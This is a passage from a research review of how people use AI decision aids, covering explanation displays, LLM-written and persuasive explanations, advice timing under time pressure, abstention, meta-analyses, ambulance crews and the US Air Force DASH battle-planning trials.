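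Showing reasons helped people both accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Showing uncertainty hardly changed how often they accepted right advice but made them much better at rejecting wrong advice. Response time and workload did not differ between the displays. In terms of the earlier model of when a review is worth its time, the chance of catching an error (d) rose from 0.55 to 0.81 and the chance of rejecting sound advice (f) fell from 0.24 to 0.11, while the minutes spent (t) stayed the same.

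The experimental conditions favored the display, however. Each student saw only three wrong recommendations per display, and an aid that is wrong three times in eight gives people a strong reason to stay alert. The reasons on the screen were also always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong, whereas real aids can make mistakes in their explanations too.

### When more detail costs time

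Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, repeated the experiment with a slightly different screen. Mercado and colleagues had added the forecast and its uncertainty in one step, but this experiment added them one at a time. All the displays gave reasons, one also gave a forecast, and the fullest gave a forecast and its uncertainty. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of the Army's research, reports that performance was again best with the fullest display and that workload did not rise. But this time people took significantly longer to decide as the detail increased.

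The layout may explain the difference. Mercado and colleagues put much of the detail into the vehicle symbols on the map and a chart, while Stowers and colleagues moved it to a separate area below the map, mostly as text and sliding scales. That second layout may have taken longer to read. The experiments did not compare the two layouts directly, so this is only a plausible explanation.

Other early results on time were also mixed. Helldin and colleagues (2014) found that information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty improved people's performance at classifying targets but slowed them down and raised their workload. Wright and colleagues (2015) had people choose routes for a team of soldiers. Extra detail lengthened their stops at checkpoints in one of two experiments. People who saw predictions as well as reasons did worse on one resource, fuel, than people who saw only reasons.

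More detail can also worsen decisions without slowing them. In a later experiment by Wright and colleagues, participants guided a convoy while software recommended changes of route. When the software gave no reason, people often accepted bad recommendations. A short reason, such as dense fog ahead, reduced these mistakes. Adding the age of the report ("1 hour") raised them again to about the same level as with no reason, although response times did not change. An hour-old report of fog is hard to interpret, since the fog may have cleared or thickened. Participants who saw the report's age also said they trusted the software more than those who saw only the reason, so trust can be a poor guide to whether added detail improves decisions.

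Displays can still show how old information is, which is sometimes vital in targeting. But the designer should also explain what the age implies, because users can't act on the age alone. For example, a report of fog could include a note that fog in this valley usually clears within two hours.

### What newer studies change

These experiments are dated in that researchers wrote the explanations themselves, for simulated aids with a few fixed factors. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), the most recent systematic review cited here, covers 17 experiments published up to January 2021, about half of them military. It found that transparency generally improved situation awareness and performance, without adding workload, when people responded to an aid's proposals or supervised it. The results varied with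 the task, the type of aid and how well the designers had built the detail into the main display.

According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a later meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues found a large gain in accuracy and a medium gain in speed from transparency, but also found that people depended more on the automation. Greater dependence is good if the aid is usually right, but it can lead to overreliance. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* notes that some experiments found no benefit from transparency, or found that decisions became less accurate because people leaned towards agreeing with the aid.

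*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when users can choose how much detail to see, as layered presentation allows. In the first of two studies, 73 students each chose between two vehicles in 150 missions. The aid recommended the wrong vehicle in 20% of the missions. The students had a plain display for 50 missions, had a detailed one for 50, and could choose between them for the other 50. Mistakes reduced a cash bonus, especially on missions marked as high-risk.

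Across the two studies, participants chose the detailed display on 41% of the missions where they had a choice. They chose it more often when a mission seemed difficult, but no more often when the stakes were higher. Having the choice did not make their decisions more accurate. Having the detailed display all the time made their decisions faster, but not more accurate.

That result should lower confidence in Mercado and colleagues' large gains, but when Tatasciore and colleagues combined it with their earlier experiments on the same task, more detail still improved accuracy, shortened decisions and reduced workload. The speed gain makes sense because the detailed display did some of the comparison for operators, marking the better vehicle on each factor with a green border. The border may also be a danger, since finding it is much quicker than checking why the aid put it there.

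*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, but automation confidence information does not* states its main finding in its title. This seems to conflict with the value of uncertainty information in Mercado and colleagues' experiment, but telling operators how confident the aid is may help less than telling them what it is unsure about, such as the effect of fog, because they can then look for fog. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, tested whether extra information would help most when people had no recommendation. The information improved decisions only when it came with a recommendation, even though people seemed to examine it more closely without one.

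### Explanations written by language models

Language models can now write a fluent explanation for any recommendation, so people don't have to prepare explanations by hand. But the explanations are no longer guaranteed to describe how the aid reached its answer.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Text to Trust*, used GPT-4 to explain the predictions of a separate AI system. The system predicted whether people earned over $50,000 a year, with 76% accuracy, and whether defendants would reoffend, with 62% accuracy. GPT-4 had no access to the system's reasoning. They instructed it to explain how each fact about a person could support the prediction, so its explanations supported wrong predictions as well as right ones.

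Showing these explanations did not significantly improve people's decisions, whether the explanations appeared one at a time or all at once. The researchers then built software that learned from earlier participants' reactions which explanations helped people decide correctly. It showed fewer explanations, and people who used it were more accurate and less likely to follow wrong advice. Choosing which explanations to show therefore helped more than showing all of them. However, the method needs records of how people responded to past cases with known answers, and a new military system may have few such records.

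Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested how persuasive the explanations should be. They recruited 320 people online and gave each 20 cases. Half predicted whether students would pass a course, and half whether people earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right roughly 67–76% of the time. One group saw nothing else, while the others also saw an explanation that was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive. To get the extreme version, the researchers asked for "a propaganda and logical fallacies style".

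| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | No significant difference between the four displays |
| Reliance | People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none. Mild persuasion had a similar but weaker effect, and extreme persuasion a smaller one still. |
| Response time | Much slower with extreme persuasion |
| People who were more accurate than the AI | 30% with no explanation, 31% with neutral text, 23% with mild persuasion and 24% with extreme persuasion |

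The differences in the last row could be due to chance. The reliance result matters more. With explanations, people's reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as their reliance on right ones, and in some cases more. If explanations let people catch errors, they should have followed right predictions more often and wrong ones less often. This analysis was exploratory, not planned in advance, but the result would explain why people relied on the AI more without becoming more accurate.

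In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the gap between how often operators accepted right advice and how often they accepted wrong advice grew from 31 percentage points with the plain display to 70 with the most detailed one. So only some explanations help people catch errors.

The measured response times also understate how much time the explanations took, because the text appeared word by word and timing began only after all of it was displayed. With the delays that Marusich and colleagues used, a 150-word explanation took about nine seconds to appear, which would matter to someone supervising several vehicles.

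The participants were members of the public making predictions about strangers, so trained operators might react differently. GPT-4o is also an old model. Two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, produced neutral and persuasive text that differed in broadly similar ways, but the researchers did not test those explanations on people.

### Detail to check and detail to convince

A detail helps someone check advice if it would look different when the advice is wrong. The two invented displays below recommend the same vehicle for the same mission. The first follows the design that Tatasciore and colleagues used. Lower scores are better, and the percentages show how much each factor counts.

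| Factor | Drone 1 (recommended) | Drone 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to destination, 80% | 20 | 24 (20, plus 4 for a headwind) |
| Ease of being spotted, 10% | 12 | 14 |
| Fuel, 10% | 15 | 13 |
| Weighted total | 18.7 | 21.9 |

The map beside this table shows rain on drone 1's route, which adds 8 to its time, but the aid's calculation leaves it out. An operator can notice this without redoing the sums, because the table lists the headwind but not the rain. With the rain included, drone 1's time is 28 and its total is 25.1, so drone 2 is the better choice.

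The second display puts the same advice into words:

> Drone 1 is the clear choice. Speed matters most on this mission, and drone 1 will reach the search area well before drone 2. It is also harder to spot. Arriving first is worth the slightly higher fuel use.

All of this follows from the aid's own figures, but none of it helps an operator notice that rain is missing. The text would read just as well if the advice were right. It is already easy to understand and shorter than many explanations, so making it clearer or shorter would not solve the problem.

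The explanations in Marusich and colleagues' experiment had the same weakness. In one example, GPT-4o predicted that a 28-year-old executive earned more than $108,000 a year, although she worked only 28 hours a week. The extremely persuasive version called her short hours "a strategic choice". The neutral version described them as less than full-time but suggested that bonuses and stock options might make up for them. Participants already had her working hours in the table of facts. The text gave them reasons to discount some of the evidence they had but added no new evidence.

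A language model could instead write text that the operator can check, such as "This plan includes the headwind on drone 2's route. It includes no weather on drone 1's route." But software would have to take those facts from the aid's actual calculation. If the language model guessed which factors the aid had used, it might mention the rain because rain is obviously relevant, and the operator might not notice that the aid had left it out.

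Even a checkable display helps only if the user has something to check it against. The students in Mercado and colleagues' experiment had intelligence messages, and the operator above has a map. If the rain is missing from the map as well, the operator will see nothing wrong with the table. The user also has to check closely, and the 2025 results suggest that people often don't. In that experiment, users could have spotted the aid's mistakes by making this kind of comparison, but the detailed display still did not make decisions more accurate.

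### Advice from several AI systems

Another way to help people catch an error is to show them a second opinion. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave advice from one, three or five AI systems to 348 people in Japan, recruited through a website for online work. Each person made 50 predictions about one of three things: someone's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater would want to see their partner again.

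Participants gave their own answer, then read each system's prediction with a short explanation, and then gave a final answer. Each system was right 70% of the time, compared with 64% for the participants' first answers.

With three systems instead of one, average accuracy on the income task rose from 70.6% to 73.7%, and median accuracy on the dating task rose from 64% to 68%. Accuracy on the reoffending task did not differ significantly. Five systems were not significantly better than one on any task. Tsuchiya and Baba did not measure how long decisions took, but people with five systems had five explanations to read.

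Some simple arithmetic suggests why five might not help much. If every system is right 70% of the time and they make their mistakes independently, the odds that the majority is right are

(0.7 ÷ 0.3)^m

where m is the difference between the two sides' votes. A unanimous group of three is right about 93% of the time, and a unanimous group of five about 99%. But a 3–2 majority is right only 70% of the time, exactly as often as a single system. The user reads five explanations and ends up with the evidence of one. In the experiment, people's accuracy did not improve significantly after they saw a 3–2 split, and on income and reoffending their confidence fell.

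The researchers had trained all the real systems on the same data, so the systems were less independent than the formula assumes. Their agreement was therefore weaker evidence than the formula suggests, just as two intelligence reports are weak corroboration if both come from one source.

People found agreement among the systems very persuasive. The following table shows how often people switched to the answer given by most of the three systems when their own first answer was different. The rates for wrong advice were calculated from how often people kept their own right answer.

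| Task | Right advice, all three agree | Wrong advice, all three agree | Right advice, 2–1 split | Wrong advice, 2–1 split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 79% | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 58% | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 68% | 37% | 35% |

When all three systems were wrong about someone's income, people who had been right gave up their answer 79% of the time. They were much less likely to do so when one system disagreed with the others, but disagreement also made people less likely to accept good advice, by a similar amount. In every column, people responded to how many systems agreed, and whether the advice was right made little difference, even though each system gave an explanation.

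Tsuchiya and Baba describe part of this as conformity, the pressure to go along with a group. Some participants said they felt pressured by repeated similar opinions. Others said they treated the predictions as votes, which is sensible because a unanimous group is usually right. The statistical evidence for pressure is weak. The researchers calculated 24 correlations between people's attitudes to the AI and how often they switched. Five were significant, when about one would be expected by chance. Only two of the five concerned feeling pressured, and the other three concerned how intelligent people thought the AI was. Giving the systems faces, names and a conversational style did not change accuracy or reliance.

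The researchers recommend drawing attention to minority views so that users stop and think, but their results only partly support this. In the groups of five, a single dissenter cut the rate at which people accepted correct advice on reoffending from 68% to 35%, and did not significantly help them keep their own correct answers on any task. A dissent would be more useful if it pointed to something the user could check, such as rain that the other systems had left out. Software could count the votes and show the result in one line, leaving the user time to look at the point where the systems disagree.

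## When to show advice: experiments under time pressure

Even a recommendation with the right facts can be shown at the wrong time. People who see it before forming an opinion may simply adopt it, while people who must answer first spend time on cases where the recommendation would have been enough. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, measured this tradeoff with and without time pressure.

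The participants, volunteers from an online work website, played doctors treating sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and a set of rules, and the participant had to choose one medicine. In one puzzle, brain fog was a sign of low blood pressure, and low blood pressure with migraine, thirst and bloating called for tranquilizers. Vitamins would also have worked, but they addressed fewer symptoms. The best medicine scored 1, an acceptable one 0.5 and a wrong one 0.

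A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable one 20% and a wrong one 20%, so it scored 0.70 on its own. It gave a short reason, such as "low blood pressure", which participants could check against the rules. One group had no AI. A second saw the recommendation with the puzzle ("advice first"), and a third saw it only after answering and could then change the answer ("advice after"). A fourth group got a random mix of these three conditions. Some participants also saw a timer with a suggested limit of 60 seconds per alien. It turned red when the time ran out, but they could keep working after that.

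In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, with the timer on in every other shift. The timer did not significantly increase overreliance on advice given first. But the comparison was flawed, because people who had worked with the timer kept up the pace after it was turned off. In the second experiment, 316 people therefore each worked for 20 minutes, either with the timer on throughout or without it.

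| | Score, no timer | Seconds per alien | Overreliance | Score, timer | Seconds per alien | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 86 | – | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 | 76 | 41% | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Advice after | 0.79 | 79 | 36% | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |
| Mix | 0.73 | 76 | 50% | 0.73 | 54 | 44% |

Overreliance here is the share of wrong or merely acceptable recommendations that people copied. Without the timer, the three groups with AI did not differ significantly on any measure. People who saw the advice first took almost as long as those who had to answer before seeing it, so they were probably working through most of the puzzle anyway.

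With the timer, showing advice first became significantly faster than the other two arrangements. This is probably because checking one recommendation takes less time than searching all the rules, and accepting it unchecked takes even less. People who get the advice after answering have already done that search. But people who saw the advice first copied 59% of the faulty recommendations. Swaroop and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, in which people start from the first answer they see and adjust away from it, stopping sooner when they are under pressure.

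The scores of the three AI groups still did not differ significantly. Overreliance matters only when the advice is faulty, which was 40% of the time, so the 15-percentage-point gap in overreliance between advice first and advice after amounts to about six more copied faults per 100 aliens. Half of the AI's faulty recommendations also earned half marks. At these average speeds, a participant would get through about 29 aliens and earn 22 points in a 20-minute shift with advice first, compared with about 22 aliens and 17 points with advice after.

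By that count, showing advice first is clearly better under pressure, but the count treats all mistakes as equally bad and assumes an endless queue of patients. With only ten patients, advice first saves a little over two minutes in total. Whether that is worth the extra copied faults depends on how much harm each one does, which is L in the earlier review formula.

### People who overrely and people who don't

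Swaroop and colleagues also split the participants in half by how often they overrelied on the AI, meaning they copied its faulty recommendations. People's overreliance in the first ten minutes predicted which half they would be in for the last ten. The half who overrelied less did better than both the AI alone and people without AI under every arrangement, with or without the timer, while the half who overrelied more never did better than both.

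Part of this is true by definition, because copying fewer faulty answers raises a person's score. To avoid this, the researchers sorted people by their first ten minutes, scored them on their last ten, and found nearly the same result.

The two halves also seemed to need different timing. In the mixed group with the timer, people who overrelied scored 55% on hard puzzles when they saw the advice first and 70% when they had to answer first. The others scored about the same either way and were faster with advice first. An aid could therefore track how each person uses its advice and require an answer first only from those who overrely, and only on hard cases.

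This idea is promising, but the experiment did not test it. The analysis was exploratory, and each half of that group probably had only about two dozen people. Detecting overreliance also requires knowing which of the aid's recommendations were faulty. The researchers knew because they had written the puzzles. Elsewhere, an organisation would have to plant errors or wait for outcomes. Personality questionnaires were no substitute, since none of the traits significantly predicted overreliance.

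### Making people think first

Asking for the person's own answer first is a form of cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it and two other forms on 199 people without a deadline. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once, in some cases with its confidence level. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

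| | No AI | Advice at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The three forms of forcing did not differ significantly from one another. As a group, they reduced overreliance, but people still did much worse on the cases the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

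Forcing also did not improve accuracy overall. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, we can infer from the table that accuracy on the other three quarters fell from about 72% to 67%. People caught more of the AI's errors but made more mistakes when it was right. Forcing is therefore worthwhile where the AI's errors do more damage than the user's, but it may not raise average accuracy.

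People rated the forcing designs as more complex. Those who trusted the AI more, or wanted to use it more often, tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a satisfaction survey could lead an organisation to choose the design with which people catch fewer errors. People who enjoy effortful thinking gained more from forcing than people who don't.

In the alien puzzles, answering before seeing the AI's advice made little difference to overreliance unless the timer was running. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar puzzles already make everyone think hard, so having to answer first adds less. It might have more effect on familiar work, where people rely more on habit.

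The time it takes to answer before seeing the AI's advice also varies with the task. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared showing advice before and after people gave their own reading of an X-ray, and Swaroop and colleagues report that people spent about the same time either way. Someone who has to look at the X-ray anyway may lose little time by writing down a first impression.

When people do answer before seeing the AI's advice, it matters which part of the decision the designer shortens. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separately varied the time before the first answer and the time for the final decision. The effect of time before the first answer depended on the task. With more time for the final decision, people were more likely to follow the AI, though they generally stuck to their first answers.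 Hurrying people after they have seen the advice may therefore make them ignore good advice.

A visible countdown can make people hurry more than the deadline requires. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people whether hotel reviews were genuine. Participants answered, saw the AI's advice and answered again. Without a time limit, they took about 30 seconds per review. When they had to finish within 30 seconds to earn a bonus, they took only 20. The limit made people who saw explanations written by ChatGPT significantly worse both at accepting correct advice and at resisting wrong advice.

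The unaided doctors in the alien experiment also rushed. With the timer, they took 44 seconds on average, well under the suggested 60, and their score fell from 0.66 to 0.51. Designers could test whether showing the clock only when time is nearly up would reduce this loss.

### Giving uncertain cases more time

When time is short, an organisation can take time from easy cases and give it to hard ones. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed a rule for dividing a fixed total time. Each case where the AI's confidence is high gets the minimum time, and the cases where it is low share the rest. They proved that this is the best split between the two groups if two assumptions hold. More time must not make people less accurate when the AI's confidence is low. It must also not make them more accurate when the AI's confidence is high, where extra time may lead them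 to doubt good advice.

Suppose a reviewer has 160 seconds for ten cases. The AI is confident about seven, with a 5% chance of being wrong on each, and unsure about three, with a 40% chance on each. The expected number of AI errors is 7 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.4 = 1.55. Suppose also that the reviewer catches 30% of errors when spending 10 seconds per case, 42% at 16 seconds and 70% at 30 seconds.

| | Seven confident cases | Three unsure cases | Errors caught |
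|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 16 seconds each | 16 seconds each | 1.55 × 0.42 ≈ 0.65 |
| Uneven split | 10 seconds each | 30 seconds each | 0.35 × 0.30 + 1.2 × 0.70 ≈ 0.95 |

With these invented numbers, the reviewer catches almost 50% more errors in the same 160 seconds. If the AI's confidence were uninformative, so that every case was equally likely to be wrong, the gain would disappear and both splits would catch 0.65 errors. If the reviewer learned nothing more after 16 seconds, the uneven split would be slightly worse than the even one, at 0.61. So an organisation needs to know how well calibrated the AI is and what its staff can do with extra time. Rastogi and colleagues recommend some minimum time even for cases where the AI is confident, because it may still be wrong. Similarly, some breast-screening programmes use an AI risk score to decide how many radiologists read a scan.

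Rastogi and colleagues first tested whether more time helps people reject wrong AI predictions. They had 47 people predict whether students would pass a course, and deliberately showed a wrong AI prediction on some cases that people could judge for themselves. People disagreed with these predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25.

They then tried the rule on a larger group, giving people 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 when it was high. Overall accuracy was 61.0%, compared with 61.5% for people who had 17.5 seconds for every case. With an added note showing whether the AI's confidence was high or low, accuracy was 61.9%, which was not a significant improvement. People with no AI and 25 seconds per case also scored 61.9%.

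The rule did help with the cases it was meant for. When the AI was unsure and wrong, people who had both the extra time and the note were right in 43.8% of cases, compared with 36–38% in the other groups with AI. The experiment could not separate the effect of the time from that of the note, but the extra time without the note made little difference. People given only the extra time also disagreed more with the AI's confident predictions, which may be because the long pauses on its weakest cases made them think it was less accurate than it was.

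People without AI were right on 61.8% of the same cases, so even the best arrangement recovered only part of the accuracy people lost by seeing a wrong prediction.

### When the aid gives no advice

If a weak prediction can do that much harm, the aid could withhold it. This is called abstention, and whether it helps depends on how people react to an aid that sometimes shows no prediction.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card, answering each one before seeing the AI's response. The AI advised about half of them on every decision. The others learned that it would advise only when its input was likely to help, and they saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. Everyone got advice on the last two decisions, where the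 researchers counted how often people switched to the AI's recommendation.

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated themselves as experts | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else | 73% | 68% |

The two groups' reactions differed significantly, although the fall among non-experts was not itself significant. Abstention seems to have kept the self-rated experts open to advice. When their first decision was wrong, those with constant advice became less willing to accept it as the session went on (from 57% to 41%), but those with the abstaining AI did not. Those with the abstaining AI also reported less mental effort, although that accounted for only about two percentage points of the rise in acceptance. The effect depended on how expert people thought they were, but not significantly on their actual accuracy.

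The researchers withheld advice at random, and all the advice the AI gave was correct. This isolates how people react to getting no advice, but a real aid would withhold advice when it was likely to be wrong, and some of the advice it gave would still contain errors. Greater willingness to accept advice helps only if the advice is good. In Swaroop and colleagues' study without the timer, people in the mixed group, who saw advice first on only some puzzles, copied its mistakes more often than people who saw it first on all of them.

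Users also need to be able to withhold an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose the questions and the language model so that the AI's answers were almost always wrong.

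In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. When the AI's answer appeared automatically, the rate fell from 35% to 1%. In the experiment that also measured confidence, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

Financial incentives helped somewhat. When people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for answering "I don't know", they consulted the AI less and were right more often. But even with reminders of the stakes before every question, people answered "I don't know" only 8% of the time with AI available, compared with 41% without it.

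The experiments show that people treated having an answer as a reason to give one instead of saying "I don't know." For a commander or doctor, "I don't know" may mean waiting for another report or test, and a display that offers only "accept" and "reject" leaves out that choice. Trusting a tool that usually works was not foolish, and the experiments' figures are a poor measure of how often AI is wrong, since newer models got many of the same questions right.

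### Do people with AI beat the better of the two?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines results from 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the differences as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

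People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). This loss occurred mostly in tasks where people chose between set options, as they do with most decision aids. In tasks where they created content, people with AI did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.19), though that gain could be due to chance.

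The result depended mainly on who was better to begin with. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One group of researchers used the same set-up for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on both of these:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
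|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. If so, human checks help least where the AI is better at the task than the person, which will happen more often as AI improves.

Generative AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 newer papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. Errors by the agents could also have affected the results, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each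 stage.

Results were better in experiments where people and AI divided the work than in those where both did all of it. Gains over people alone were also larger in experiments that included explanations of the AI's advice, whereas the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect of explanations. Neither pattern proves that dividing the work or explaining the advice caused the better results, since the experiments that did so may differ in other ways.

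These averages don't show whether a person should stay involved in a decision. An organisation may not know whether the person or the AI is better until it has tested both. The AI can also make rare errors that barely change its average accuracy but that only a person would catch. But showing that human review improves decisions requires comparing the reviewed decisions with the AI's own, which most of these experiments did not do.

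The alien puzzles were an exception to the average. With the timer, people with AI scored 0.73–0.76, higher than both the AI alone (0.70) and people alone (0.51). One plausible reason is that everything needed to check the advice was on the screen.

### From online puzzles to ambulance crews

With puzzles like these, researchers can control the difficulty, the AI's errors and the time limit, and they know the right answer to every case. The puzzles are therefore good for showing that the order of advice can change behaviour, but they are much weaker evidence of how large the change would be among trained staff. Swaroop and colleagues point out that their puzzles required no prior knowledge and that nobody could come to harm. *AutoAnalysis* found that people recruited through online work sites tended to benefit less from AI than other participants, so studies of them may understate how much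 an aid helps professionals.

Some evidence suggests that time pressure has a similar effect on more realistic work. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) covers 560 AI-assisted estimates in pathology, half of them made under time pressure. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its answer), average reliance rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under pressure. The effect was in the same direction as in the alien experiment but much smaller.

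Short sessions also miss what happens after months of use, when people may grow complacent, tire of alerts or learn when the aid is reliable. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes.

Ambulance crews often lack the complete and accurate symptoms that the alien doctors had in the puzzles. For *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 emergency medical workers in the United States, and 19 described information becoming distorted as it passed from the caller through the dispatcher. One worker had answered calls for abdominal pain and found patients in cardiac arrest. An aid that relied on the dispatcher's notes would have given confident advice about the wrong condition, and the crew would have had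 to see the patient to know it was wrong.

Crews also work in pairs. One partner may assess and treat the patient while the other questions the family, so the person reading the screen may not be the one with the evidence. Several workers said that under stress they fall back on training and protocols. They also described tunnel vision, concentrating on the urgent task and missing other signs. Requiring a typed answer before showing advice could make the tunnel vision worse.

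Asking for an answer before showing advice might still suit ambulance crews, because they already form a "primary impression" of the patient before choosing a treatment. An aid could record that impression by voice and interrupt only if its advice differed. It could also give advice on the drive to the patient, when a minute's reading doesn't delay treatment. One paramedic uses that time to look up the protocols a call is likely to need. The laboratory experiments compared advice a few seconds before or after an answer, but for ambulance crews it may be more useful to choose between giving advice during the drive and giving it at the bedside.

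These suggestions go beyond the interviews, which recorded what workers said about their jobs and did not test an aid. Many of the workers were also new to the job, and the 12 with basic certification averaged under two and a half years of experience. Those interviewed worried about legal liability, privacy, unreliable technology and losing their professional judgement. Some services already use AI to help take emergency calls, and one worker complained that callers ended up being asked only a few basic questions.

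## AI-generated battle plans in the US Air Force's DASH trials

Air battle managers direct air operations from radar aircraft and ground stations. They receive taskings, or requests for action, such as planning an airstrike, protecting a drifting ship or investigating a strange radio signal. Besides choosing a weapon for a strike, they may need to add a second aircraft, an intelligence plane and a data link, and many taskings can arrive at once, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. The finished plan, which the military calls a course of action, sets out who does what, when and with which resources.

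Since April 2025, the US Air Force has been testing software that drafts parts of these plans, in a series of trials in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming).

### How the trials divide the work

The Air Force has divided command into 52 decisions, in what it calls the Transformational Model. It can then choose whether a person, a machine or both should make each decision. Each trial in 2025 covered one decision. The enemy radar in this table is an invented example.

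| Trial | Decision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Which actions are possible, allowed and desirable | Destroy the radar, jam it or leave it alone? |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Which weapon or other resource suits the action | Which aircraft and missile should destroy it? |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | What else the plan needs, and when | Which tankers and jammers should support the strike? |

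Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, regards limiting AI to narrow tasks as a safeguard. He argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that people can still sense what the results of a narrow task should look like, so they can check the software's work.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the trials, uses "in the loop" and "on the loop" in an unusual way. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, he describes a human in the loop as someone who helps to build the decision, and a human on the loop as someone who makes the final choice from recommendations the computer has already sorted and prioritised. Both would usually count as "in the loop", because a person approves the plan either way. They differ in who narrows down the options, which matters a great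 deal when there are hundreds.

The DASH trials compare battle managers working with and without AI. In DASH 2, programmers from six companies and one military team watched crews work unaided, then built and adjusted their tools over two weeks with the crews' advice. The organisers compared the speed, number and quality of decisions.

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that crews in DASH 1 made decisions seven times faster on average with the tools than without them. The software also produced three times as many valid solutions, with an error rate similar to people's. These were initial results, and Henley writes for the Air Force's public affairs staff. The crews did the unaided run first and the aided run used a similar scenario, so practice may explain some of the gain in speed, but probably not all of it.

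### Thousands of options in DASH 2

In DASH 2, the software ranked the weapons available for each target and often gave reasons. It took less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people did, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Their accuracy was similar to people's.

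Other officials gave different numbers. Major General Robert Claude, who works with Ohlund's team, said that people made three plans in about 16 minutes and AI made ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that this is 400 times faster per plan. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the machines were 16 times faster. The officials may have been describing different tools or different parts of the task.

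About 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, although Ohlund said a single fix would have raised this to more than 90%. At 70%, a set of three plans would contain about one invalid plan, while a set of 300 would contain about 90.

The flaws in the bad plans were not obvious. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gives the example of a plan to use an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather, when its sensor may not find the target. The rest of such a plan could be sound, so a battle manager has to know both the weather and how the weapon works to reject it.

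### Comparing the best machine with typical people in DASH 3

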